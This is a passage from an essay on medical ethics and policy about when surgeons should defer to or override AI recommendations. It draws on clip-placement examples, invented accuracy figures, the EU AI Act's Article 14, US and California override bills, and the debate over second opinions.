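In the clip case, an X-ray of the ducts taken with dye during the operation would qualify if it clearly showed that the structure in the clip applier was the cystic duct. A smear on the lens exactly where the AI has marked danger would also qualify, though it only discredits the warning and doesn't show that the duct is safe. Feeling certain would not qualify, because surgeons who are about to cut the main duct often feel certain too.

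### Replacing the surgeon's estimate or adding to it

Deferring to the AI means letting its answer replace our own reasoning, which goes further than giving that answer a lot of weight. Pozzi and colleagues explain this with a definition of authority from the philosopher Keren (2007). Under this definition, when an authority states a belief, we get both a reason to believe it too and a "preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence".

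This can be sensible. A general practitioner who averages a guess about an MRI scan with the specialist's reading will usually make the reading worse. The specialist has looked at the same scan and has already taken into account anything the general practitioner noticed. In terms of probability, the surgeon can ignore their own judgement without loss if:

P(danger given the AI's output and the surgeon's judgement) = P(danger given the AI's output)

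This is a much stricter condition than greater accuracy. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the surgeon 85%, with independent errors. The AI's answer is right in 98% of the cases where the surgeon agrees with it and in 61% of those where the surgeon disagrees. If the surgeon has to choose one of the two answers, the AI's is still better. But a surgeon who treats the AI as an authority in Keren's sense will be 90% confident in its answer either way, and so will miss that disputed cases most need a further check.

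Bjerring and Busch avoid this problem by assuming that the AI will have more information than even expert doctors. A study of retinal scans that they cite shows why this assumption matters. An AI made the wrong referral recommendation in 5.5% of cases, while the two best specialists did so in 6.7% and 6.8%. The differences between the AI and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patient's history and notes, as they normally would. Bjerring and Busch mention a reviewer's suggestion that junior doctors may have a stronger obligation to follow an AI because they often have less information than experienced ones.

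In the clip case, the assumption is false for most current systems because they receive only the video. Their output can't replace the surgeon's knowledge of the particular case, even if they interpret the video better than the surgeon does.

Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, argues more broadly that there is an "epistemic gap" between medical statistics and the individual patient, who may be an outlier, and that a physician can at least narrow it by interpreting general knowledge in light of the particular case. This seems right about outliers, but it favours the surgeon less than it might appear to. A surgeon's experience also consists of earlier patients, and the surgeon has to generalise from them to this one, just as a formula does. The surgeon's real advantage is specific observations that the AI never received.

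Tacit knowledge, the trained gut feeling of someone who has done an operation many times and can't fully say why this one looks wrong, is harder to assess. Bjerring and Busch allow that it might excuse a doctor from following a superior AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that calling it an excuse puts the burden of proof on the doctor and makes clinical experience the lesser source. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles and found repeated claims that clinical reasoning depends on experience, intuition and a sensitivity to context that AI lacks. These arguments are mostly about what physicians contribute, and they don't measure how often a gut feeling is right.

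The success of the combined tools that Yang and colleagues reviewed suggests that surgeons' judgement contains information the software lacks. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis with 302 physicians from 41 countries, reported by HealthExec, physicians with an AI's help were more accurate than either the physicians or the AI alone, and the least experienced gained the most. Both results count against replacing the human estimate, so a gut feeling probably deserves some weight on average. But Mezzina and colleagues found a weak link between confidence and accuracy, so the strength of that feeling may be a poor guide to when the surgeon should reject the AI's answer.

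Opacity makes it harder to tell whether the AI has already taken the surgeon's evidence into account. Human experts are opaque too, as *When the Algorithm Speaks First* acknowledges, since a radiologist who recognises a lesion at a glance can't explain how. But the surgeon can ask that radiologist whether they knew about the patient's earlier operation. With software, the surgeon must already know which inputs it receives. This is easy for a system that uses only video, even if nobody can explain how it turns the video into a red patch. For a system that also uses scans, blood results and written notes, it is much harder to tell which facts affected the output.

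If the AI's answer shouldn't simply replace the surgeon's, the two have to be combined somehow. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests, as one option, adding the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescaling the result. If the surgeon thinks there is a 5% chance that the structure is the main bile duct and the AI puts it at 65%, the combined figure is 35%. The method is simple, but it gives both sources equal weight regardless of their accuracy. It also assumes that their percentages mean the same thing. Grote and Berens doubt this because neural networks are often overconfident and people's stated confidence can differ a lot from a mathematical probability.

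Older research suggests a better option, in which a hospital could record the surgeon's own estimate before the AI's output appears and let a tested formula combine the two. In 1941 Wittman tested a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It used 30 ratings drawn from the patient's history and a psychiatric examination, many of them rather vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists used every day. Grove and Meehl report that the scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff. Humans supplied the observations, and the scale only set the weight given to each one. A result like this supports replacing the surgeon's way of weighing the evidence, but not discarding what the surgeon has observed.

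### From what is true to what to do

A surgeon may have good reason to act against an AI's answer to a factual question even when that answer is the best available, or to act on it even when it is probably wrong. On the invented figures for the clip case, the chance of real danger after a disputed warning was only 1.4%, so the surgeon should believe the warning is false. But suppose injuring the duct would be a hundred times as bad as spending a few minutes on a check that reliably prevents the injury. The check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, so the surgeon should stop, as the AI recommends, even though the warning is probably false.

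In the bleeding variant, though, a surgeon might think the AI is probably right that the spot is unsafe and still have to clip there, because the patient is losing blood and there is no safer way to stop the bleeding in time.

In the planning variant, the AI model's output combines an estimate of the woman's surgical risk with a recommendation to leave her gallbladder in. The estimate could be better than any the surgeon can make. But the recommendation also depends on how likely she is to have more attacks without the operation, how bad they would be, and how much risk she would accept to avoid them. A surgical risk score measures none of these, so the surgeon can defer to the AI on the estimate and still disagree with the recommendation.

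Bjerring and Busch accept that if a system designed to eradicate a disease recommends a treatment that conflicts with the patient's central values, doctor and patient can look for an alternative. Their argument, the strongest published one for deference, is therefore mainly about what a doctor should believe. Pozzi and colleagues add that an AI's output rarely settles a medical question on its own. Their exception is software that screens images of the eye for diabetic damage, where the question is narrow and the image contains most of the information needed to answer it.

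### Where the argument is strongest

Deferring to the AI is easiest to defend when the question is factual and someone can later check the answer. The AI should also have a record of being right more often than comparable surgeons when they disagree about similar patients, and it should have all the relevant information the surgeon has. Finally, the surgeon must use the AI's answer as a fact to consider while the choice of treatment is still open.

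Estimating the risk of death around an operation probably comes closest to meeting these conditions. Hospitals can compare the estimates with outcomes for large numbers of patients, and many of the relevant facts are already in the record. The comparisons that Yang and colleagues reviewed also favour scoring tools for ranking patients by this risk. If a surgeon thinks a patient's risk is 10%, but a score that has proved well calibrated at that hospital puts it at 5%, the surgeon should normally plan on 5% unless the score leaves out a specific fact. This would be a bad policy without local calibration, because a score that ranks patients well can still badly overstate their risk. If the hospital has a tested formula that includes the surgeon's estimate, the surgeon should use that instead.

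Measurements taken from preoperative scans are another good candidate for deferring to the AI. The surgeon and the software can work from the same images, and a colleague can repeat a disputed measurement. These measurements also depend less on knowledge of the individual case that the software might lack. Whether a particular product measures more accurately than a particular surgeon still has to be tested.

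Recognising anatomy during an operation meets fewer of the conditions. In the clip case the question is factual, and an X-ray with dye can often answer it. But the AI lacks some of the surgeon's evidence, and none of the studies described earlier measured how often such a system is right when it contradicts an experienced surgeon. The case for deferring is somewhat stronger for a trainee, or for a general surgeon working near a nerve that a specialist would recognise more easily. For an experienced surgeon with a stable patient, the better reason to heed the red patch is that checking carries little risk. In the bleeding variant checking is much riskier and the AI is also likely to be less reliable, so the case for deferring is weak.

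The case for deferring to the AI is weakest when the choice is whether to operate. Even if a perfectly calibrated model calculated her exact risk of a complication, the woman in the clinic would still have to decide whether being free of the attacks was worth that risk.

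## The surgeon's final say and what justifies it

The final say is the authority to decide the treatment after hearing all the advice. Even if surgeons should rarely defer to an AI during an operation, it doesn't follow that the operating surgeon should have this authority. A hospital could give it to a second surgeon, or require a hold (a pause for a further check) after every warning. Defenders of the surgeon's final say often appeal to autonomy, but that word covers several claims, and an AI recommendation affects some more than others.

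### What surgeon autonomy means

The most familiar meaning is discretion, the freedom to choose among acceptable options. Dr Parker had it in the embolism case because the guidelines left the choice of treatment to the physician. An AI recommendation favours one option, but advice alone doesn't reduce discretion. A hospital reduces it by requiring surgeons to follow the advice, or by demanding a written justification only from those who don't. Discretion never extended to plainly wrong options, such as cutting the main bile duct.

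Surgeons also have authority over the operating team. Assistants and nurses need one consistent set of instructions, especially when a patient is bleeding, and would need it even if the AI recognised ducts better than any surgeon. Since an overlay issues no instructions to the team, it barely affects this authority. That would change if the hospital let anyone in the room halt the operation when the screen turned red, or bought a robot that locked its own instruments.

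Autonomy can also mean freedom from being made to perform an act one judges harmful. An AI recommendation threatens this freedom only if someone turns it into an order to act. In the clip case, the AI's recommendation is to stop, so a rule enforcing its warnings would impose only a short delay. In the reverse case, the surgeon believes the structure is the main bile duct, but the screen shows no warning and the hospital treats a clear screen as an instruction to carry on. Making the surgeon clip the duct would seriously violate this freedom, while letting them refuse would delay the operation by only a few minutes.

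The freedom to refuse is harder to apply in the bleeding variant, where doing nothing is also harmful. A surgeon who declines one step in the middle of an operation still has to keep the patient safe, for instance by calling a colleague. More importantly, this freedom protects surgeons who want to stop, so going ahead despite a warning needs a different justification.

### Answering for the outcome

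One argument for the surgeon's final say is that whoever answers for the outcome must control it. In *"Care smarter" is the right goal*, the heart and chest surgeon Khalpey says he is the author of the plan and accountable for the result. He objects to tools that give him a recommendation he can't question, because he will have to defend the decision however it was made. Khalpey holds senior posts at an AI company, so he is not opposed to the technology itself.

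His argument relies on the principle that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control. But a hospital can satisfy this principle either by giving the surgeon control or by not holding the surgeon responsible for decisions that someone else made. Jacobs asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer should answer for harm from AI-driven surgery, and treats the question as open. If a hospital required its surgeons to stop at every red patch and accepted responsibility for the delays, the surgeons would have less control but wouldn't be unfairly held responsible. Whether a hospital could do this depends on liability law.

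It also isn't obvious why fairness to the surgeon should decide how to treat the patient. The argument is better if it starts from what the patient is owed. Pozzi and colleagues link accountability to being able to reconstruct for the patient why a treatment was chosen. After a bile duct injury, someone who understood the decision should be able to explain it to the patient, and saying that the screen was green would be a poor explanation.

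This is a good reason for an identifiable person to decide, but it doesn't show that they should be free to ignore a warning. A surgeon who stopped, took an X-ray of the ducts and then clipped could explain the decision better than one who clipped immediately because it felt right.

### Operating against one's own judgement

Another argument for giving surgeons the final say is that they have to perform the operation. Even when ordered to follow a particular plan, a surgeon still makes nearly all of the small choices, such as how hard to pull on tissue and when to change course. A surgeon who thinks the plan is wrong may hesitate or make these choices badly. The plan might also call for a procedure they rarely perform. So ordering a surgeon to follow the AI's plan could make the operation less safe, even when the AI is right about which plan is best.

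Suppose the AI recommends leaving part of the gallbladder behind and the surgeon wants to complete the standard operation. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the standard operation would cause a serious complication in 6 out of 100 patients like this one. Partial removal would cause one in 4 out of 100 if done by a surgeon who often performs it, but in 7 out of 100 if done by this surgeon, who is reluctant and has little practice at it. The AI would be right that partial removal is the better operation, but ordering this surgeon to do it would cause a serious complication in one more patient per hundred than letting them complete the standard operation.

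The obvious reply is to change the surgeon. Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, discuss a hypothetical patient who might refuse an AI-assisted robotic operation and ask for the conventional one. If her surgeon isn't technically comfortable doing it, they recommend seeking advice and perhaps sending her to someone with more experience of it. They also suggest that a surgeon who is more at ease with the robot should have a colleague available in case the operation has to become an open one. In the invented example, handing over to a practised colleague would lower the risk to 4 in 100. A handover is easy to arrange two weeks ahead but may be impossible at night in a small hospital.

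It is also unclear how much reluctance affects a surgeon's performance. Surgeons sometimes carry out plans they argued against in a meeting, and they may do so well.

Like the freedom to refuse, the argument strongly supports a surgeon who won't follow an order to act, but gives little support to one who won't follow an order to pause. Some checks require skill, but a surgeon can put down the clip applier and look at the duct from another angle without believing the warning is right.

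### Keeping the skills for when the AI fails

Surgeons who hand decisions to an AI may also lose the ability to make them. Chappell and Teven say the surgeon could become more of a "computer operator", and they urge junior surgeons to keep learning manual skills. Their commentary doesn't measure lost skill, but the mechanism is plausible. A surgeon who always waits for the overlay gets less practice at recognising anatomy, so becomes worse at noticing when the overlay is wrong. Trainees may never acquire the skill. These systems are least tested in bleeding and other unstable conditions, so surgeons could lack the skill when they most need it.

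However, having the final say does little to prevent this, because surgeons maintain the skill by making the judgement, whether or not it prevails. A surgeon with complete authority who accepts every suggestion gets no more practice than one who has to accept them. But a surgeon who must identify the cystic duct before the overlay appears gets practice in every operation, even if a rule then requires them to stop at a red patch. Disputes are also a minority of cases (10% to 22% in the invented examples given earlier), so a rule about who wins them can't greatly change how much practice surgeons get.

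Letting the surgeon overrule the AI for the sake of practice also raises an ethical problem. If the AI is more likely to be right in a particular dispute, today's patient bears a risk for the benefit of future ones. Practising on recorded operations and simulators would be fairer, though they can't reproduce everything about a live operation.

A surgeon's final say is only useful if the surgeon can make good decisions without the AI, so a hospital that relies on the surgeon's judgment as a safeguard needs to test that skill.

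### Limits surgeons already accept

Professional autonomy exists for the patient's benefit. A surgeon's freedom to decide differs from a person's freedom to run their own life, because the patient bears the consequences of the surgeon's bad decisions. The surgeon's freedom is therefore justified only as far as it leads to better care or respects what the patient wants, and a rule that restricts surgeons doesn't wrong them if it makes operations safer.

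Surgeons already work under many such rules. Before the first cut, the team goes through a checklist to confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the site. For many cancers, the surgeon discusses the treatment plan with specialists from other fields at a meeting called a tumour board. The critical view of safety also restricts when a surgeon may clip. Jacobs credits standards created by the American College of Surgeons and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, with fundamentally improving care. He also points to aviation, where standardisation and training helped make a dangerous industry very safe. These are his own views, not the College's policy.

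Checklists and tumour boards are precedents for requiring a further check after an AI warning, but they give much less support to letting the AI choose the operation. A further check would be much like another item on a checklist, where everyone must follow the same steps and anybody in the room can see whether the team has done them. Tumour board members can explain their reasons and listen to the surgeon's, whereas the AI's red patch is a judgement about one patient that usually comes without reasons.

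Autonomy can also belong to the profession as a whole. In a column by Jacobs (2025), *Surgeons Should Be “At the Table” in This AI Era*, the surgeon Carla Pugh argues that surgeons, not industry, should define good care. She wants surgeons to tell manufacturers which variables matter, such as anatomical complexity, because automated assessments will otherwise miss them. A surgeon could agree with Pugh and still accept strict rules for individual surgeons, provided surgeons helped write them. In the clip case, the profession as well as the developer would then have a say in how readily the screen turns red.

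### The power to override in official texts

Official texts mostly favour letting humans override AI. The most detailed is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, wording as of July 2026), which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while using them. They must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely.

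Article 14 doesn't guarantee the surgeon the final say. It regulates how developers design AI systems and doesn't stop a hospital from punishing a surgeon who overrides one. The power to override belongs to whoever is assigned oversight, and Article 14 doesn't require that person to be the operating surgeon. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data.

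It also doesn't apply to surgical AI yet. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical AI tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the device. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the high-risk obligations on AI in medical devices.

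Even then, Article 14 might not be the rule that governs them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a December 2025 proposal to exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, which include Article 14. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment also lets the Commission limit the Act's application where a sector's own law has equivalent AI requirements. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3 for a reform of medical device law that would remove overlapping AI requirements. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament still had to vote and then negotiate with the member states, but a European surgeon's power to override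 the AI could eventually come from a different law.

Pozzi and colleagues quote several other texts with similar provisions, including guidance from the World Health Organization, American Medical Association policy, the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, and FUTURE-AI, an international guideline on AI in healthcare.

| Text | What humans must be able to do | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|
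| AI Act, Article 14 | Disregard, override or reverse the output | In any particular situation, "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| WHO, 2021 | Override the system's decisions | None in the quoted passage |
| AMA, 2024 | Intervene or override the output | "With few exceptions" |
| Montreal Declaration, 2018 | Make the final decision, freely and with adequate information | Where time and circumstance permit |
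| FUTURE-AI, 2025 | Overrule predictions | "When necessary" |

Pozzi and colleagues object that provisions like these let humans overrule an AI without specifying when they should. The phrase "when necessary" leaves the surgeon to decide, without guidance, when overruling is necessary. Someone with algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, could use the same power to overrule a reliable system.

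Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a roller coaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, to show that wrongful overruling can cause harm. Five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that comparable medical cases are largely undocumented. Such cases may be rare, or hospitals may not record them. If a surgeon ignores a correct warning and injures the duct, the notes may mention only the injury.

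None of these texts can serve as a decision rule for a disagreement, as the objection says. But this seems a little unfair as a criticism of Article 14, which is meant to guarantee that someone can stop or ignore a faulty system whatever the fault is. A list of permitted reasons would defeat this purpose, since the most dangerous faults may be ones nobody anticipated. Hospitals and professional bodies are better placed to decide when surgeons should use this power to overrule the system, because the answer depends on the operation and the tool.

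### Bills to protect clinicians who override

A surgeon who is allowed to override an AI may still be afraid to do so if the hospital tracks and penalises overrides. Senators Markey and Blumenthal tried to address this in October 2025 by introducing the US Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025). According to congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act* (2025), hospitals and other organisations that use AI to support clinical decisions would have to allow timely overrides, provide training and set up an oversight committee. They could not retaliate against clinicians for appropriate overrides or for reporting concerns. LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) still listed the bill as pending in a Senate committee at the end of August 2026.

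The bill would also limit the sharing of data that links overrides to individual clinicians. This would make it harder for managers to punish clinicians who override often, but could make it harder to find those who override badly. A hospital could presumably still count disagreements between clinicians and the AI without naming the clinicians.

California's AB 2575 is more specific about when an override is justified, though its versions differ. Under the version in LegiScan's *CA AB2575*, hospitals and clinics would have to tell workers that they may override the AI if they judge it necessary to meet the standard of care (the level of skill the law expects) or to comply with the law. A California Legislature analysis describes a version that also covers overrides the worker considers appropriate for the patient.

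The difference would matter in the clip case. If the patient is stable, stopping to check would rarely fall below the standard of care, so meeting that standard would hardly require clipping despite the warning. But the surgeon might sincerely consider clipping appropriate, which could satisfy the broader wording. In the bleeding variant, both wordings could cover a surgeon who clips the vessel because waiting would endanger the patient. The broader wording protects the surgeon's discretion, while the narrower one mainly protects a surgeon who would otherwise have to give substandard care.

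Protection from retaliation raises a similar problem. In April 2026 a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, noted that the bill might shield workers from any professional accountability. Legislators then amended it so that employers could not retaliate solely because a worker had overridden the AI or relied on it, but the worker would still have to meet the standard of care. This seems a sensible compromise because it lets a hospital act against a surgeon for careless surgery without treating every override as misconduct.

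If a surgeon can always override the AI, the developer of a faulty system might argue that the surgeon's failure to do so was the real cause of the harm. CalMatters reports that AB 2575 would also stop developers and hospitals from using this defence to escape liability, and lists discussions of the bill in both chambers on 31 August 2026. A separate California bill, AB 1979, would require health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when they use AI.

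### Real and nominal control

Many of these provisions reflect the idea of meaningful human control, which began in debates about automated weapons. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, quoted by Pozzi and colleagues, formulate it as the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of relevant decisions and thus morally responsible for them. In medicine, this often means that a clinician monitors the AI and can override it.

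Pozzi and colleagues also mention a more demanding version, in which a system should respond to the moral reasons of the people it affects, and someone should override it when it doesn't. On this view, control can take forms other than a veto during the operation. If a hospital's surgeons set the warning threshold themselves, after weighing missed ducts against false alarms, and revised it when they saw the results, they would arguably have more control over the overlay than surgeons who can only ignore each red patch as it appears.

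The main objection to relying on a veto is that the surgeon may have neither the time nor the information to use it well. A surgeon who can't tell good advice from bad has only nominal control. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the related point that people may judge an AI's decisions poorly because it isn't always clear how the system reached them. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, one commenter argues that Article 14 of the Act assumes there will be a moment when a person can still intervene. A log can record that someone pressed the override button without showing that the action was still reversible at that point.

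The surgeon has the most control in the planning variant, because there are days to find out which facts the risk model received and whether its scores have been accurate at that hospital. In the bleeding variant, the surgeon has full control of the instruments but almost no control over how well they decide whether to follow the AI's warning. Whether they followed or overrode it, they would be close to guessing about the software, so they would have to rely on what they can see and whatever they had already learned about the system's weaknesses.

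The problem gets worse if the machine does the cutting. A surgeon can ignore an overlay without doing anything, even when distracted, but has to step in to stop a robot that makes decisions under supervision. If the surgeon is distracted, the robot carries on, and an override works only if it comes before the cut.

In the clip case, the surgeon can get the time that real control requires by waiting to close the clip. A required hold would stop the surgeon from clipping immediately, but it would give them a chance to check whether the warning is right before making an irreversible decision.

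## Asking another surgeon to break the tie

While the clip is still open, the surgeon has time to ask a colleague to break the tie with the AI. This is attractive because the team responds to the AI's warning but a person still decides. Whether it makes the patient safer depends mostly on how often the colleague would make the same mistake as the surgeon.

### Why surgeons can argue with each other

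Suppose the colleague looks at the structure in the clip applier and says it is too wide for a cystic duct. The surgeon answers that a stone has stretched it, and pulls the gallbladder aside to show where the two join. The colleague points out that some tissue still covers the back of the triangle. Either of them might change their mind, or they might agree they need an X-ray. Each reason they give refers to something the other can look at and dispute.

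Kempt and Nagel, who proposed the rule of disagreement in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), argue that physicians resolve disagreements by explaining their diagnoses with evidence and medical theory, both of which a colleague can challenge. Schuitmaker and colleagues found a similar argument in the literature they reviewed: equally experienced physicians learn to explain their reasoning to each other, which can expose errors and blind spots, whereas an algorithm can't be an equal "sparring partner".

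The surgeon can't change a red patch by giving reasons, however good, because the patch responds to changes in the image. The surgeon could adjust the system's settings until the patch disappeared, but Kempt and Nagel point out that this would only confirm what the surgeon already believed. They also doubt that explanation software solves the problem. One such method, LIME, estimates which features of the input most influenced an output. In the clip case, it might highlight one edge of the structure, but the surgeon would still have to rely on their own assumptions to work out why that edge mattered.

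This part of their argument is somewhat out of date. Software built on a language model can now give reasons in words and respond to objections, so a surgeon could have something like an argument with such a planning tool. But the reasons it gives, even if plausible, may not describe what produced the recommendation.

### Whether an AI can be an epistemic peer

An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as reliable on a question as oneself. Two equally experienced surgeons looking at the same duct are a good example. Kempt and Nagel adopt the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own, so learning that a peer disagrees should make one less confident.

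Kempt and Nagel count only fully licensed physicians as peers in diagnosis, and they expect peers to give reasons. An AI meets neither condition, however accurate it is. Pozzi and colleagues also doubt that an AI can be a peer, because it is hard enough to tell whether two people are peers, and the usual criteria, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to software.

Clinicians who have used these tools disagree about the role the tools play. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 people who screen for or diagnose melanoma, 25 of whom had experience with AI. Some described the AI as one tool among many, and others as an expert guide for the inexperienced. Experienced clinicians mostly used it to check decisions they had already made, and treated it as a real second opinion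 only in a few unclear cases.

If we apply the definition of a peer to each question separately, an AI might nearly meet it when measuring a spine from a scan, but not in the clip case, where it lacks the surgeon's case-specific knowledge.

An AI's output can matter even if the AI isn't a peer. A nurse who thinks a patient has no fever should reconsider if a thermometer reads 39°C, even though the thermometer gives no reasons. How much the nurse should reconsider depends on how reliable the thermometer is. Kempt and Nagel consider treating second opinions simply as more evidence, but reject the idea because physicians treat a colleague's second opinion as a diagnosis equal to their own. That may be true of colleagues, but it doesn't show that we have to treat an AI's output the same way. The surgeon might still want a colleague's help, either because the colleague adds information or because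 the colleague can share responsibility for the decision.

### The rule of disagreement

Responsibility is the main concern behind the rule. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, reconstruct the argument for it roughly as follows:

1. A physician who disagrees with a second opinion has to justify the final diagnosis. If the two opinions agree, this extra burden doesn't arise.
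2. When the second opinion comes from another physician, the two can exchange reasons, and the physician in charge can use them to justify the decision.
3. When it comes from an opaque AI, no such exchange is possible.

The physician therefore can't ignore the AI, whose purpose is to check the diagnosis, but can't properly answer it either. Kempt and Nagel propose that when the AI's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, another physician must give a second opinion. If the AI agrees, the physician may carry on. *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, their short summary of the paper, describes the other physician's view as a third opinion "to break the tie".

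Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, then dies before the two can discuss it. They think the physician may not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This seems too strict. If a radiologist died after writing a report, the surgeon could reasonably rely on it and take responsibility for doing so. But the surgeon couldn't ask the radiologist about anything unclear, which is a good reason to consult someone else if the report is surprising.

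Kempt and Nagel consider the reply that accuracy is enough. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, and society handles the resulting harms through compensation rules. An accurate AI could arguably have the same status. Kempt and Nagel answer that following the more accurate party only decides a disagreement, whereas resolving it requires reasons. I expect most patients to care more about whether the decision is right, so the rule needs evidence that it produces better decisions.

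Kempt and Nagel limit the rule to systems that produce a complete diagnosis, and exclude those that only supply information or settle part of the problem. A system that marks a danger zone on a video image probably belongs in the excluded group, so applying the rule to the clip case extends it beyond that limit. They also accept that where no doctor is available, the need for care may outweigh their concerns about responsibility.

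Some conflicts don't need a tie-break. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) illustrates this with three patients who may have breast cancer. For one, the physician has copied the treatment history wrongly. For another, the machine has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no symptoms. Once somebody notices the error, the team should follow whichever side didn't make it. Both conclusions are defensible only for the remaining patient, where the machine reports early cancer and the physician sees none. In the clip case, nobody knows at first which kind of conflict it is, so a colleague can help just by noticing a smeared lens or a misread scan.

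### Objections to the rule

Jongsma and Sand dispute the premise that agreement needs no further justification. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can tell whether they really agree only by comparing their reasons. A physician who asks for a second opinion should also be able to explain why they were unsure and why they chose that colleague. An opaque AI can't explain its agreement any better than its disagreement. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement with the AI requires another physician, agreement does too. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did without the AI. They consider this a substantial reason to reject the rule, though they worry less about opacity in simple visual tasks such as classifying skin cancers.

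An agreement can be wrong, but that doesn't mean agreements need as much checking as disagreements. In the earlier invented example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the surgeon 85%, with independent errors. They agree in 780 of 1,000 cases, and both are wrong in 15 of them. Suppose a colleague who is also right 85% of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, reviewed all 780. She would catch about 13 of the 15 errors but also dispute about 115 correct answers. If the surgeon's and the AI's errors overlap, as in the version with 900 agreements and 75 shared errors, she might catch about 64, though she would probably find those cases difficult too. The case for checking agreements therefore depends on how often a hospital's surgeons and software are wrong together.

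Whether the rule saves time also depends on what the hospital did before. If two physicians already examine every case, replacing one with an AI and calling a second physician only for disputes would cut second examinations from 1,000 to 220 in this example. But if one surgeon normally decides alone, as in most gallbladder removals, the same rule adds 220 consultations. If the alarm had the same error rate as the duct detector described earlier, the surgeon would have to call a colleague in about four out of five safe operations.

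Lang questions the premise about exchanging reasons, asking in the title of a reply whether physicians who request a second opinion are "really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic". The doubt is fair, because a surgeon who calls a colleague over may want only a yes or no, and "looks fine to me" gives no more reasons than a screen without a warning. If consultations usually go like this, the colleague contributes another fallible judgement, and its value depends on its accuracy and independence.

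Pozzi and colleagues object that asking for another opinion could cause harm in the embolism case, because treatment works only if the patient gets it promptly. They add that the other physician might recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves the clot. The two physicians could discuss their recommendations, but this wouldn't settle the disagreement with the AI. Pozzi and colleagues also see no reason to assume that the other physician is free of the limits and biases that affect the one in charge.

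The objection about delay is weaker than it looks in the paper's example, because Dr Parker's patient is stable and a phone call takes a few minutes, but it is decisive in the variant where the patient is bleeding. A third recommendation is also less of a problem in the clip case than in the embolism case. If the surgeon wants to clip, the colleague wants to dissect further and the AI marks danger, the team can at least leave the clip open while they talk. The objection about shared biases is the most serious, and it is easier to assess with numbers.

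### How accurate the colleague has to be

When the surgeon and the AI give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their votes cancel out, so in a majority vote the colleague decides. In the same invented example, the surgeon and the AI disagree in 220 of 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 135 of these, or 61%. The colleague has to be right in more than 61% of disputes to do better than always following the AI.

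We assume that the second surgeon is as accurate as the first, at 85%, and that the AI's errors are independent of both surgeons'. If the two surgeons' errors are also independent of each other, disputed cases are no harder for the second surgeon than any others, so she is right in 85% of them. Her tie-breaking vote would then raise overall accuracy to 95%.

Surgeons who trained in similar ways and look at the same tissue are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose she shares half of the surgeon's errors:

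- In the 135 disputes where the surgeon is wrong, she is right half the time, or in 67.5.
- She makes 150 errors per 1,000 cases, and 75 of them fall on cases the surgeon also gets wrong. The other 75 fall among the 850 cases the surgeon gets right, an error rate of 8.8%. In the 85 disputes where the surgeon is right, she is therefore right in about 77.5.
- In total she is right in 145 of the 220 disputes, or 66%.

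More generally, if she shares a proportion *q* of the surgeon's errors, she is right in 85 + 120(1 − *q*) of the 220 disputes.

| Share of the surgeon's errors that she also makes | Right in disputes | Overall accuracy with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (independent) | 85% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 66% | 91.0% |
| 58% | 61% | 90.0% |
| 70% | 55% | 88.6% |
| 100% | 39% | 85.0% |

If the second surgeon shares more than about 58% of the first surgeon's errors, the hospital would do better to follow the AI in every dispute than to let her break the tie. Her vote would still be better than always following the first surgeon, unless she shares all of the first surgeon's errors.

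The assumption about the AI's errors matters too. If the surgeon, the AI and the colleague all make some of the same mistakes, the surgeon and the AI won't disagree in those cases, so nobody will call the colleague.

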